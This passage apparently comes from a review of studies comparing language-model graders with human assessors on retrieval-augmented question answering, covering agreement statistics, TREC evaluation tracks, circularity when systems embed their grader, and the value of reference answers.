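Agreement was much lower in *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), which uses ten questions about each of 33 company sustainability reports. Some questions ask for a figure. Others ask, for example, whether the company has identified significant ways of cutting its emissions and, if so, what they are. Analysts wrote the reference answers, and two specialists settled ambiguous cases. An annotator and three grader set-ups each labelled the same 330 answers from a retrieval-augmented system as correct, incomplete or incorrect.

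Llama 3.1 8B matched the annotator's label on 165 answers (50.0%) when its prompt contained only the answer and the reference, and on 179 (54.2%) when the prompt also included the question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also received the question, matched on 227 (about 69%).

| | Claude: correct | Claude: incomplete | Claude: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 120 | 36 | 18 | 174 |
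| People: incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 | 63 |
| People: incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 | 93 |
| Total | 138 | 66 | 126 | 330 |

Kappa for this table is about 0.51, but the paper's main text reports agreement of over 80% because it treats "correct" and "incomplete" as the same label. Most of the disagreement involved the middle label, "incomplete". Of the 63 answers that people called incomplete, Claude agreed on only 24 and marked 25 wrong.

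Claude was also strict. Human graders marked 54 answers "correct" that Claude did not, while Claude marked only 18 "correct" that they did not. Claude therefore put the share of correct answers at 41.8%, compared with the human graders' 52.7%. Mankour and colleagues welcome this bias because they think a public benchmark should not overstate how well systems perform. That is reasonable, but a company deciding whether its system is good enough to launch would probably want a grader that does not underestimate it by 11 points.

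Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B as a grader, so the choice of grader cannot alone explain the gap between their results. In *Judge's Verdict*, the model's kappa was 0.730, which by that paper's formula requires exact agreement on at least 73% of answers. On the climate questions, its agreement was 54% at best. Both studies used three possible marks and supplied a reference answer. The different prompts may have contributed to the gap, but the questions and the annotators' preparation also differed.

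### Systems built for particular organisations

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, report the closest agreement of all. They built a test for shop analysts with help from the South Korean retailer GS Retail. The sales records, reviews and customer inquiries are simulated because real ones are confidential. In a typical question, the model must give one seller's total revenue, and the reference answer is $11,296.83. Ten models answered 1,680 questions each, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus graded all 16,800 answers.

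Three annotators independently labelled 2,500 of these answers. They agreed almost perfectly with one another (0.975 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters). The grader, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached a kappa of 0.960 with their majority verdict, and two graders from other companies reached 0.959 and 0.939. Because Qwen3.6-Plus was also one of the ten models under test, the researchers checked whether it favoured its own answers. The results did not suggest that it did, since it scored them 0.7 percentage points too high compared with one outside grader and 1.2 points too low compared with the other.

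The researchers also checked the grader against a program that puts numbers, dates, names and lists into a standard form and compares them by fixed rules. On the 10,890 answers of these kinds, about two-thirds of the test, the program accepted 46.8% and the grader 47.3%, so a language model was hardly necessary for them. The program cannot handle the remaining 5,910 answers, which are free text. A cruder program that only checked whether the answer contained the reference did much worse, accepting 34.5% of all the answers from GPT-5.4, compared with the grader's 50.8%.

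Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that explains to university students how to postpone an exam, and tested it on 43 questions. Three people and GPT-5.4 each scored the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. Kappa between GPT-5.4 and the human consensus, with partial credit for neighbouring marks, was 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. GPT-5.4 gave higher correctness marks on average (1.44, against 1.24 from people), and its correctness mark matched the human consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers.

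The human graders also found correctness harder to judge than groundedness. Their average kappa with one another was 0.60 for correctness and 0.87 for groundedness. The model may also have had less information than they did. Each question has a written reference answer, but the paper describes giving the model the retrieved passages and does not mention giving it the reference. Without the reference, the model had to infer correctness from the passages, and an answer that followed them closely would look correct even if it missed the point of the question. This would be consistent with the model's generous grading, though the paper does not test it directly.

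The deployed chatbot runs on a compressed version of a small Llama model. When Farinas and colleagues scored answers from the uncompressed version, kappa for correctness rose to 0.463 and the number of matching marks rose from 18 to 30. They conclude that agreement improves as answers get better. However, the whole change comes from twelve extra matches among 43 questions, and the two set-ups also differed in their software. Average correctness rose by 0.19 points in the human scores but by only about 0.04 in the grader's. Farinas and colleagues warn that a university relying on the grader would therefore underestimate what it loses by running the compressed version.

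In *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Garcia Hernandez et al. (2024) collected 155 questions from an internal chat channel at the payment company Visa and used coworkers' replies as references. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and both GPT-4 and company experts graded them from 1 to 5. The two gave the same mark on only 29.7% of answers, but agreement rose to 82.6% after the researchers merged marks 1 to 3 into "reject" and 4 and 5 into "accept".

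Much of that agreement could be due to chance. People rejected 72% of the answers and GPT-4 rejected 77%, so they would agree on about 62% by chance alone, which gives a kappa of about 0.54. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on only 36.8% of the answers, while a program that rejected everything would have agreed on 72%. Since people accepted only 28% of the answers, Llama must have accepted at least 35% of all the answers when people rejected them. Both models are now old, and the Llama result is mainly useful as a warning about very small graders.

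*Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems* (Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues) compared two systems, one using GPT-4o-mini and the other Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 questions in Portuguese from consultants at the Brazilian firm Visagio. Experts at the firm wrote the reference answers and rated the systems' answers from 1 to 5. The grader, Prometheus 2, is a model trained for grading. Its kappa with the experts was 0.250, and it ranked the two systems in the opposite order. It gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 4.1 and Gemini 4.0, whereas the experts gave them 3.5 and 4.5.

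Pairwise comparison worked better in the same study, where Prometheus 2 and the experts picked the same answer 80% of the time. A general-purpose model with a few examples in its prompt agreed with the experts on only 60% of pairs, although it preferred Gemini almost as often as they did (73.3% against 75.0%). Two graders with those preferences would agree on about 62% of pairs by chance, so the general-purpose model matched the experts' overall result without showing that it could tell which individual answers were better.

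These percentages cannot all come from 50 questions, because 75.0% of 50 is 37.5. The researchers may have left out ties or unusable verdicts, but they do not say so. Only one expert made each judgment, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. The reversed order of the two systems is a large effect and perhaps holds despite these problems. The ranking of grading methods is much less certain.

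In *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif* (Brabant, 2026), the French telecoms company Orange tested ready-made metrics from four toolkits, including Ragas. Two employees used a 1-to-5 scale to rate answers to 96 questions about the company's offers and customer service. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.85, which is a rough ceiling for any metric. Metrics that use the reference answer generally correlated better with the human ratings. The strongest were those of RAGChecker, a toolkit that compares claims in the answer with claims in the reference. Faithfulness metrics, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly. METEOR, a word-matching measure from 2005, did surprisingly well.

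With 96 answers, the margins of error are wide. A more serious problem, Brabant points out, is that a metric could correlate with human ratings by estimating only how easy the question is, because easy questions tend to get better answers. Such a metric would ignore the answer and give every system the same score. The study tested only one system, so it cannot rule this out. One metric that examines only the retrieved passages correlated with the answer ratings at nearly 0.7, and Brabant suspects that it partly measures how easy the question is. Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context*, the page that accompanies the published scores and code, recommends checking the available metrics at the start of each new project.

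### Why the figures differ so much

The table lists kappa between model graders and human graders for correctness or overall answer quality. The values for the Visa and climate studies are calculated from their published counts and rates.

| Study | What the questions ask for | Marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Numbers, dates, names, lists and short texts | 2 | 0.96 |
| Han and colleagues | Mostly facts and short explanations | 3 | 0.81 for the best grader |
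| Wang and colleagues | Help with payment data | 2, merged from 5 | 0.54 |
| Mankour and colleagues | Figures and summaries of company plans | 3 | 0.51 |
| Miyaji and colleagues | Technical knowledge for consultants | 5 | 0.25 |
| Farinas and colleagues | Explanations of exam rules | 3 | 0.14 and 0.46 |

The type of answer probably affects agreement most. A grader has almost nothing to interpret when the reference is $11,296.83, but when it is a summary of a company's climate plans, the grader has to decide how many details an answer may leave out. People struggle with that decision too. They agreed with one another almost perfectly on the retail answers, well in *Judge's Verdict* and only moderately on the exam rules, and the graders' agreement with people followed the same order. But high agreement among people does not guarantee that a grader will agree with them. On groundedness, the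 three people who rated the exam chatbot reached a kappa of 0.87 with one another, while the grader reached only 0.40 with their consensus.

Complete references are hardest to write for open questions, so the effect of reference quality is hard to separate from that of question type. Incomplete references may explain Claude's strictness on the climate questions, as terse official replies did in the South Korean fire-safety study. Mankour and colleagues acknowledge that their references for questions requiring several steps of reasoning are somewhat subjective.

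The number of labels in a grading scale has a large effect on percentage agreement. In the climate study, the same 330 verdicts give 69% agreement with three labels, 78% if "incomplete" counts as wrong and 84% if it counts as right. Kappa changes less, from 0.51 to 0.57 and 0.64, because it allows for chance agreement. The wording of a scale can also create disagreement. In the Visa rubric, a 1 is for an answer that is off topic or invented, and a 2 is for an honest admission that the system cannot answer. In one case an expert gave a 2 and GPT-4 gave a 1, although both judged the answer useless.

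The share of good answers also distorts kappa. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test based on intelligence reports, three analysts rated the same 100 items. At least two gave the same mark 99% of the time, yet their average kappa was 0.24, partly because most items received the same high mark and partly because one analyst was stricter. The exam chatbot's grader gave the wrong correctness mark more often than the right one, so these factors do not explain its poor agreement.

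Finally, measured agreement depends on which human verdict the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 13 healthcare studies and found agreement rates with experts of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Studies with one annotator per answer, such as the consultancy study, cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the annotator.

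### What a shared reference leaves untested

A high kappa in these studies means that a model can judge whether two texts have the same meaning, but not necessarily which one is true. The human and model graders worked from the same references, so a wrong reference would mislead both and they would still agree.

The reference answers for the climate questions record what each company states in its own report. Mankour and colleagues note that inaccuracies and greenwashing in these reports can carry over into the evaluation. If a company understates its emissions, the annotator and the grader will both mark as correct an answer that repeats the understated figure.

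The studies also do not show that human expertise was necessary, because the annotators had references to rely on, as did the two raters of the fire-safety answers. A test-set author who has reliable references from elsewhere can therefore leave most of the comparing to a strong grader, but these results do not help an author who cannot obtain the correct answer.

In the retail study, a separate model checked all 16,800 answers against the evidence each system had retrieved, without seeing the reference answers. It judged 11,202 answers to be supported, but the grader that had the reference answers marked 4,145 of those (37%) as wrong.

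## Results from the TREC evaluation campaigns

The studies described so far compared language-model graders with people on about ten systems at most. TREC, a series of shared tests run by the US standards institute NIST, makes this comparison on dozens of systems. The organisers of each test, or "track", publish questions and a document collection. Teams from universities and companies run their own systems on the questions and submit the answers, which assessors paid and trained by NIST then judge.

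Researchers can compare a grader with the assessors on single answers. They can also rank all the systems by each set of scores and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings. With 45 systems, that means comparing 990 pairs of systems.

The track on retrieval-augmented generation began in 2024 with 301 questions from Bing's search logs, including one about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The organisers collected the questions shortly before the deadline to reduce the risk that models had already seen them. Teams either searched 113 million web passages themselves or used 100 passages that the organisers supplied for each question. They then wrote answers of up to 400 words with citations.

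### Checking citations in 2024

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, tested whether GPT-4o could check citations as well as human assessors could. The budget limited the test to 45 submissions on 36 questions, and to the first passage that each sentence cited. GPT-4o and the assessors each read one sentence and its cited passage at a time and rated the support as full, partial or none.

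For 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of them. Four of the cells below were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Assessors: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
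| Assessors: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

Kappa for this table is only about 0.33. GPT-4o chose a higher label than the assessor for 31% of the pairs and a lower one for 13%. On TREC's point scale for citations, its labels averaged 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the assessors' labels. Yet tau between the GPT-4o and assessor rankings of the 45 systems was above 0.79, which means the two rankings put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

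Thakur and colleagues then had another person label 537 randomly chosen disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. On the pairs that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One assessor marked "no support" for a statement that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Another accepted a claim about Harry Styles that was not in the passage, possibly because they remembered it from elsewhere. GPT-4o sometimes missed a claim at the end of a sentence, or marked "partial support" when the passage shared only the sentence's theme.

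Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative for this task. The evidence is suggestive, but it depends on one person, who was as lenient as the assessors were strict. That person marked half of the disputed pairs "full support", while the assessors marked 47% of them "no support". A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely, with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs from the first 22 questions. Two models that make similar judgments probably share some of their errors, so a second model is a weaker check than a second person.

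### Are assessors who correct a model's labels still independent?

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. The two groups contained different questions, so the results are not strictly comparable. But GPT-4o used its three labels in similar proportions in both groups, and easier questions seem unlikely to explain a rise of 16 points.

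GPT-4o's label may have helped the assessors notice a phrase they would have missed. They may also have accepted it to save effort, in which case the 72% partly measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of ways grading by models can mislead, calls such uncritical acceptance the rubber-stamp effect. It cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it even when it was demonstrably wrong.

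The assessors changed more than a quarter of the labels, so they were not simply accepting them. On the remaining disagreements, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the assessors on 37%. This counts against Thakur and colleagues' suggestion that the assessors mainly overruled obvious mistakes, because the independent person should then have sided with the assessors on most of these disagreements. Seeing the label first therefore made the assessors agree with the model more often without making their objections much more reliable.

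Dietz and colleagues propose inserting deliberately wrong labels into the assessors' work and counting how many they catch. Alternatively, a second group could label the same pairs unaided. Without such a check, a developer who asks staff to correct a grader's verdicts should not treat the corrected verdicts as independent evidence that the grader is accurate.

A model's drafts may bias assessors' verdicts less when they are used in an earlier step of grading. In the study by Pradeep and colleagues, assessors who edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets did not agree noticeably more with GPT-4o when they later decided which answers contained each nugget. This may be because they still had to read every answer without a suggested verdict.

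### Nugget scores with more and less human work

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) summarizes results from 2024 in which Kendall's tau between automatic and human nugget rankings ranged from 0.727 to 0.901, depending on which human procedure served as the reference. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, so the rankings disagreed on about 5% to 14% of pairs. Pradeep and colleagues found closer agreement when the model only matched nuggets to answers than when it also wrote the nuggets.

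They also warn that agreement on individual questions was not yet good enough to show where a system fails. Their example about the slave trade suggests one reason. The assessors' edited list had separate nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, and the sample answer contained none of them. The nuggets printed from GPT-4o's own list were broader, and the answer covered more of them. Such differences greatly affect the score on a single question but tend to average out over many questions.

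The 2025 track had 105 longer questions, generated by software from clusters of related searches, and received more than 150 submissions across its tasks. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the assessors managed to judge 22 of the questions, choosing the ones they preferred, and scored 20 systems' answers by hand. Even this most manual version of the evaluation used nuggets that models had drafted and assessors had edited, so the human reference was not fully independent of the models.

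The table gives some of these systems' strict vital scores, which measure the share of essential nuggets that an answer fully contains. Human involvement decreases from left to right.

| System | People edit nuggets and match them | People edit nuggets, model matches them | People choose relevant passages, models do the rest | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
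| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| uema2lab_rag_fewdoc | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The first two columns of scores use the same nuggets and differ only in whether the assessors or GPT-4.1 matched them to the answers. All 20 systems scored higher with GPT-4.1. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues had found the opposite, with GPT-4o stricter than the assessors. Correcting the 2025 scores for the strictness measured in 2024 would therefore have moved them further from the assessors' scores. Such a correction has to be measured again whenever the grader or the type of question changes.

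The fully automatic version reproduced the assessors' ranking much better than their scores. Based on published scores rounded to two decimals, it reversed the order of 15 of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 systems. The assessors' scores differed by at most 0.05 within each of those 15 pairs. Two versions of the same system may well differ by that little.

The results for citation checking were similar. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B ranked the systems much as the assessors did but gave higher scores. For example, it gave Kun-Third 0.50 for weighted precision, compared with the assessors' 0.36. The assessors ranked no-llm-refined first for citations, with 0.84, although it had come last for nuggets. Its name suggests that no language model wrote its answers, so it may have scored well by copying its sources, which Gao and colleagues found that citation measures can reward.

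### How rankings can agree when single labels do not

The 2025 track also invited teams to submit graders that rated, from 0 to 4, how many parts of a question a passage covered. The best of the 36 entries gave the same rating as the assessors for only 30% to 34% of the passages. The highest kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21, and two entries that matched the assessors on 32% of passages had a kappa of about zero.

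Upadhyay and colleagues found that an ensemble of models ranked the search systems much as the assessors did. Both put the same two systems at the top, with scores that differed by about 0.02 on nDCG, which measures how well a system places the most relevant passages first. In the rating task, however, an ensemble from the organisers, probably the same one, matched the assessors on only 27% of the passages.

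The contrast between agreement on labels and agreement on system rankings is even clearer in Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements*. They collected 42 sets of model labels for 4,423 question-passage pairs from a 2023 TREC track on search. On a four-point scale, kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, while tau for the resulting system rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The set with the highest tau had a kappa of only 0.18. In that set, 17 passages had the top label, compared with 377 in the assessors' labels.

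This is possible because a system's score averages many labels. Suppose that a system answers a share p of the questions correctly, and that the grader accepts a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. The expected score is

E = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Suppose a grader accepts a correct answer with probability s and an incorrect one with probability f. If s is greater than f, and both are the same for every system, the better system has the higher expected score, even if individual verdicts are unreliable. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the grader misjudges three answers in ten. A system that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.58, and one that is right half the time has 0.50. With 1,000 answers per system, the standard error of the 0.08 gap is about 0.02, so the grader will almost certainly rank the two correctly. With 50 answers per system,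 the standard error is about 0.10, and the grader will rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. Agreement on a single question is weak for the same reason, since the score may depend on only ten or twenty nuggets.

The argument fails if the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose the weaker system writes unusually persuasive answers and the grader accepts half of its wrong ones, so that f is 0.5 for that system alone. Its expected score rises to 0.60 and it overtakes the better system. More questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

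Agreement on labels is also a poor predictor of agreement on rankings. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke organised DRAGUN, a 2025 track on judging whether news articles are trustworthy. For each of 30 articles, assessors researched the subject on the open web and wrote a rubric of questions with short answers. For an article in The Verge about Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple, the rubric included a question about what The Verge is. The systems wrote 250-word reports, and GPT-OSS 120B marked which of the rubric's answers each report contained.

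The model's labels matched the assessors' 86.7% of the time, but 86.4% of the assessors' labels were "none". Kappa for the labels was 0.50, while tau for the ranking of the 26 systems was 0.872. In the track's other task, in which systems proposed questions that a careful reader should investigate, kappa was nearly the same at 0.47, but tau was only 0.678. Zhang and colleagues report both kappa and tau, as any comparison of this kind should.

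A high tau is therefore enough for a team choosing between clearly different systems. But a hospital or law firm that wants to flag wrong answers before anyone acts on them needs agreement on individual answers, and a tau of 0.9 is no evidence of that.

### Systems that contain their own grader

The most serious reason a grader might treat systems differently is that some of them use the same grader internally. For example, a retrieval-augmented system can have a model rate the retrieved passages and keep only those rated highest. If the same model with the same prompt later grades the system, the system has already selected its passages using the grader's criteria. Dietz and colleagues call this circularity.

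They simulated it with UMBRELA, the model-based tool that the organisers used in 2024 to rate passages. They took the 60 best search submissions and compared UMBRELA's ranking of them with the assessors'. Tau was 0.84, meaning that the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 8% of the pairs of submissions. They then re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's ratings, as if every team had built the tool into its system, and scored the re-sorted lists with both UMBRELA's ratings and the assessors'.

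The re-sorted lists were generally better according to the assessors' labels, so using a grader inside a system is a sensible way to improve it. But UMBRELA could no longer measure the improvement. Tau fell to 0.63, with 18% of system pairs ordered differently, and was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, under UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' labels.

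The simulation is close to a worst case, because every system used the same ratings that were later used to score it. A real team would probably use another model or prompt. Sorting all the lists by the same ratings must also have made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank, so circularity may not account for the whole fall in tau. The inflated scores are harder to attribute to anything but circularity. The 2024 data also include one real case, a submission that included a model-based grader and scored 0.81 with UMBRELA but 0.63 with the assessors. Dietz and colleagues studied search results, not written answers, but the same mechanism would apply to a system that drafts several answers and keeps the one its grader rates highest.

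### The organisers' case and the critics' reply

The organisers argue that automatic grading is a good surrogate for human grading for comparing systems. They can support this with two years of results from different graders, questions and submissions, and with the errors that their own assessors made. Their practical argument is that there are never enough assessors. Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track*, report that a plan to have assessors judge the answers in that track did not go ahead. Instead, NIST supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the systems' answers with them.

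Dietz and colleagues do not dispute the high correlations, but they argue that most of the systems tested did not contain the grader and that future systems will. Some 2025 submissions may already contain it. One is called "nuggetizer", which is close to the name of the organisers' grading software, and several have GPT-4.1 in their names, the model that merged the nuggets and graded the answers. They also quote Ian Soboroff, who helps coordinate the assessors at NIST, on a longer-term problem. If a model's labels are treated as correct, no system can score higher than that model, because a more accurate system will lose marks wherever the two differ.

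The two sides are closer than they may appear. Nick Craswell of Microsoft co-wrote both the nugget study and the critics' paper. Dietz and colleagues accept model grading in research if it has recently been validated against people, other measures supplement it, and the researchers can show that the grader did not influence the system. They advise organisers to keep the grader's identity and prompt secret, rotate graders, and collect fresh human labels every year.

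The organisers' evidence is convincing for systems built without knowledge of the grader. It does not apply well to a company that writes both its system and its test, because the same engineers choose the prompts for both and adjust the system after every round of scores. The gap between grader and human scores could then widen with each version, and the company would need new human labels to detect it.

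### Keeping people in charge of the nuggets

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes a different division of labour, in which people decide what a good answer must contain and the model only looks for it. An expert reads answers from several systems in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights important passages or writes notes. In one example, about avocado farming in Mexico, the expert notes that the fruit's popularity has led to a rise in crime. The model then rephrases the note as a question that it can check in every answer. The expert can edit the wording and immediately see which answers would match.

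The expert forms an opinion before the model offers anything, which is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. The expert also sorts the nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". Answers that contain an "avoid" nugget, which is a known error, score lower. TREC's scoring measures only recall, so it does not penalize these errors.

Dietz describes a prototype and gives no measurements of how well it works. Experts who start from the systems' answers may overlook a fact that every system missed. The DRAGUN assessors avoided this by doing their own research first, which took more time. In the prototype's final step, the expert checks whether the ranking agrees with their impression of the systems and can adjust the weights of the nuggets. The expert could catch a badly worded nugget this way, but could also adjust the weights until the ranking confirms what they already believed.

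Both approaches also need a person who can recognise the important facts and the errors. The DRAGUN assessors could look up who owns The Verge, but an author without medical training who reads ten fluent answers about a drug interaction might highlight the same mistake in all ten and make it a "must have".

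## Experiments that change what the grader is given

The studies that compare graders with people differ in their questions, graders and annotators, so they cannot show how much of a grader's accuracy comes from the reference answer. An experiment can isolate this by keeping the question, the answer being graded and the grader fixed while changing one other item in the prompt, for example by removing the reference or replacing it with a false one.

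### Grading without a reference

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each. The questions were meant to be hard but have clear answers. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a firm's accounts for 2023 if the firm pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023, then $9,000 in March 2024 and again in March 2025. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, charges nine months of it ($7,875) to 2023, and records $4,875 as still owed. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the older chatbot test.

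Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators, who had the references, labelled each of the 1,200 answers and marked an answer wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no majority or were mostly unsure.

Five of the models then served as graders. In the pairwise version, a grader received one right and one wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. As a reference, it had either nothing, its own answer or an expert's answer. The table shows the graders' agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa and split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

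| Grader | Answered correctly: none | Own | Expert's | Answered wrongly: none | Own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

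When GPT-4o graded with its own answers as references, it reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. With an expert's references, it reached 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong, so the difficulty of grading those questions explains little of the gap. Using its own wrong answer may be worse than using no reference (0.16 against 0.30), though the margins of error overlap.

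Most tests of retrieval-augmented systems require the grader to judge one answer alone, which is harder than picking the better of two. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Giving it an expert's reference answer raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.81. The 0.59 is probably low because most models get the easy questions right, which lowers kappa.

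Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one. A correct answer from a model can also serve as the reference. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders reached a kappa of 0.69 with experts' references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. A test-set author can therefore use a model's drafts instead of having an expert write references from scratch, but still needs someone who can check them.

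### Does a much stronger grader still need the reference?

Those five graders date from 2024. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and a typical one asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six versions of a system built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

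| Grader | Kappa with reference | With retrieved passages | With question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Opus without the reference did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B with it. The comparison is a little unfair to the graders without a reference, because they also lacked the rule for how far a number could deviate. But the missing rule can hardly explain most of a drop from 0.98 to 0.56.

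The retrieved passages barely helped Opus. For questions about medians, this is because a grader cannot confirm a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. But even when the answer lay in a single paper, Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers without the passages and 30% with them. A paper on solar cells often reports the efficiency of its best cell alongside those of control cells and secondary designs, so an answer of 16.5% may correctly quote one cell's efficiency when the question asks for another's.

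Across all questions, Opus without help accepted 11.1% of wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of correct ones. It put overall accuracy at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled only because wrong answers happened to be about four times as common as correct ones. With the same error rates, a system that was right 80% of the time would score only about 58%.

The grading error rates also varied with the system being graded. One system could query the database of devices and answered 52.6% of questions correctly, but Opus, grading without a reference, put its accuracy at 66.4%. Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that only retrieved text. When Opus was also given the database queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. It detected, for instance, that some queries computed a mean when the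 question asked for a median.

Without references, the two Qwen graders got the ranking badly wrong. Both gave first place to the system that retrieved nothing, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers for all six systems, but this one relied entirely on what the model had learned in training. Part of the explanation is probably that a closely related grader relying on similar knowledge would judge those answers plausible.

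### Too generous or too strict?

Earlier work suggests that graders without a reference are generally too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that graders tended to accept wrong answers in all three languages tested. In some settings, adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human labels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate general chatbot answers and found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good in isolation.

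The Qwen graders fit this pattern, since they accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong solar-cell answers without help. Opus fits it only in part. It wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected, but only because so many of the answers were wrong. On a more accurate system, it would have wrongly rejected more than it wrongly accepted, making the score too low. A developer therefore can't correct for a missing reference by assuming that the score is too high. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references first, which would show how often the grader makes each kind of error.

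### What source passages can replace

Passages are much more useful for checking groundedness. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its passages did not give the cost. A grader given only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When the same grader also received the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

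Kumar and colleagues tested three graders on a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that a grader flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. On one of the test collections, a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

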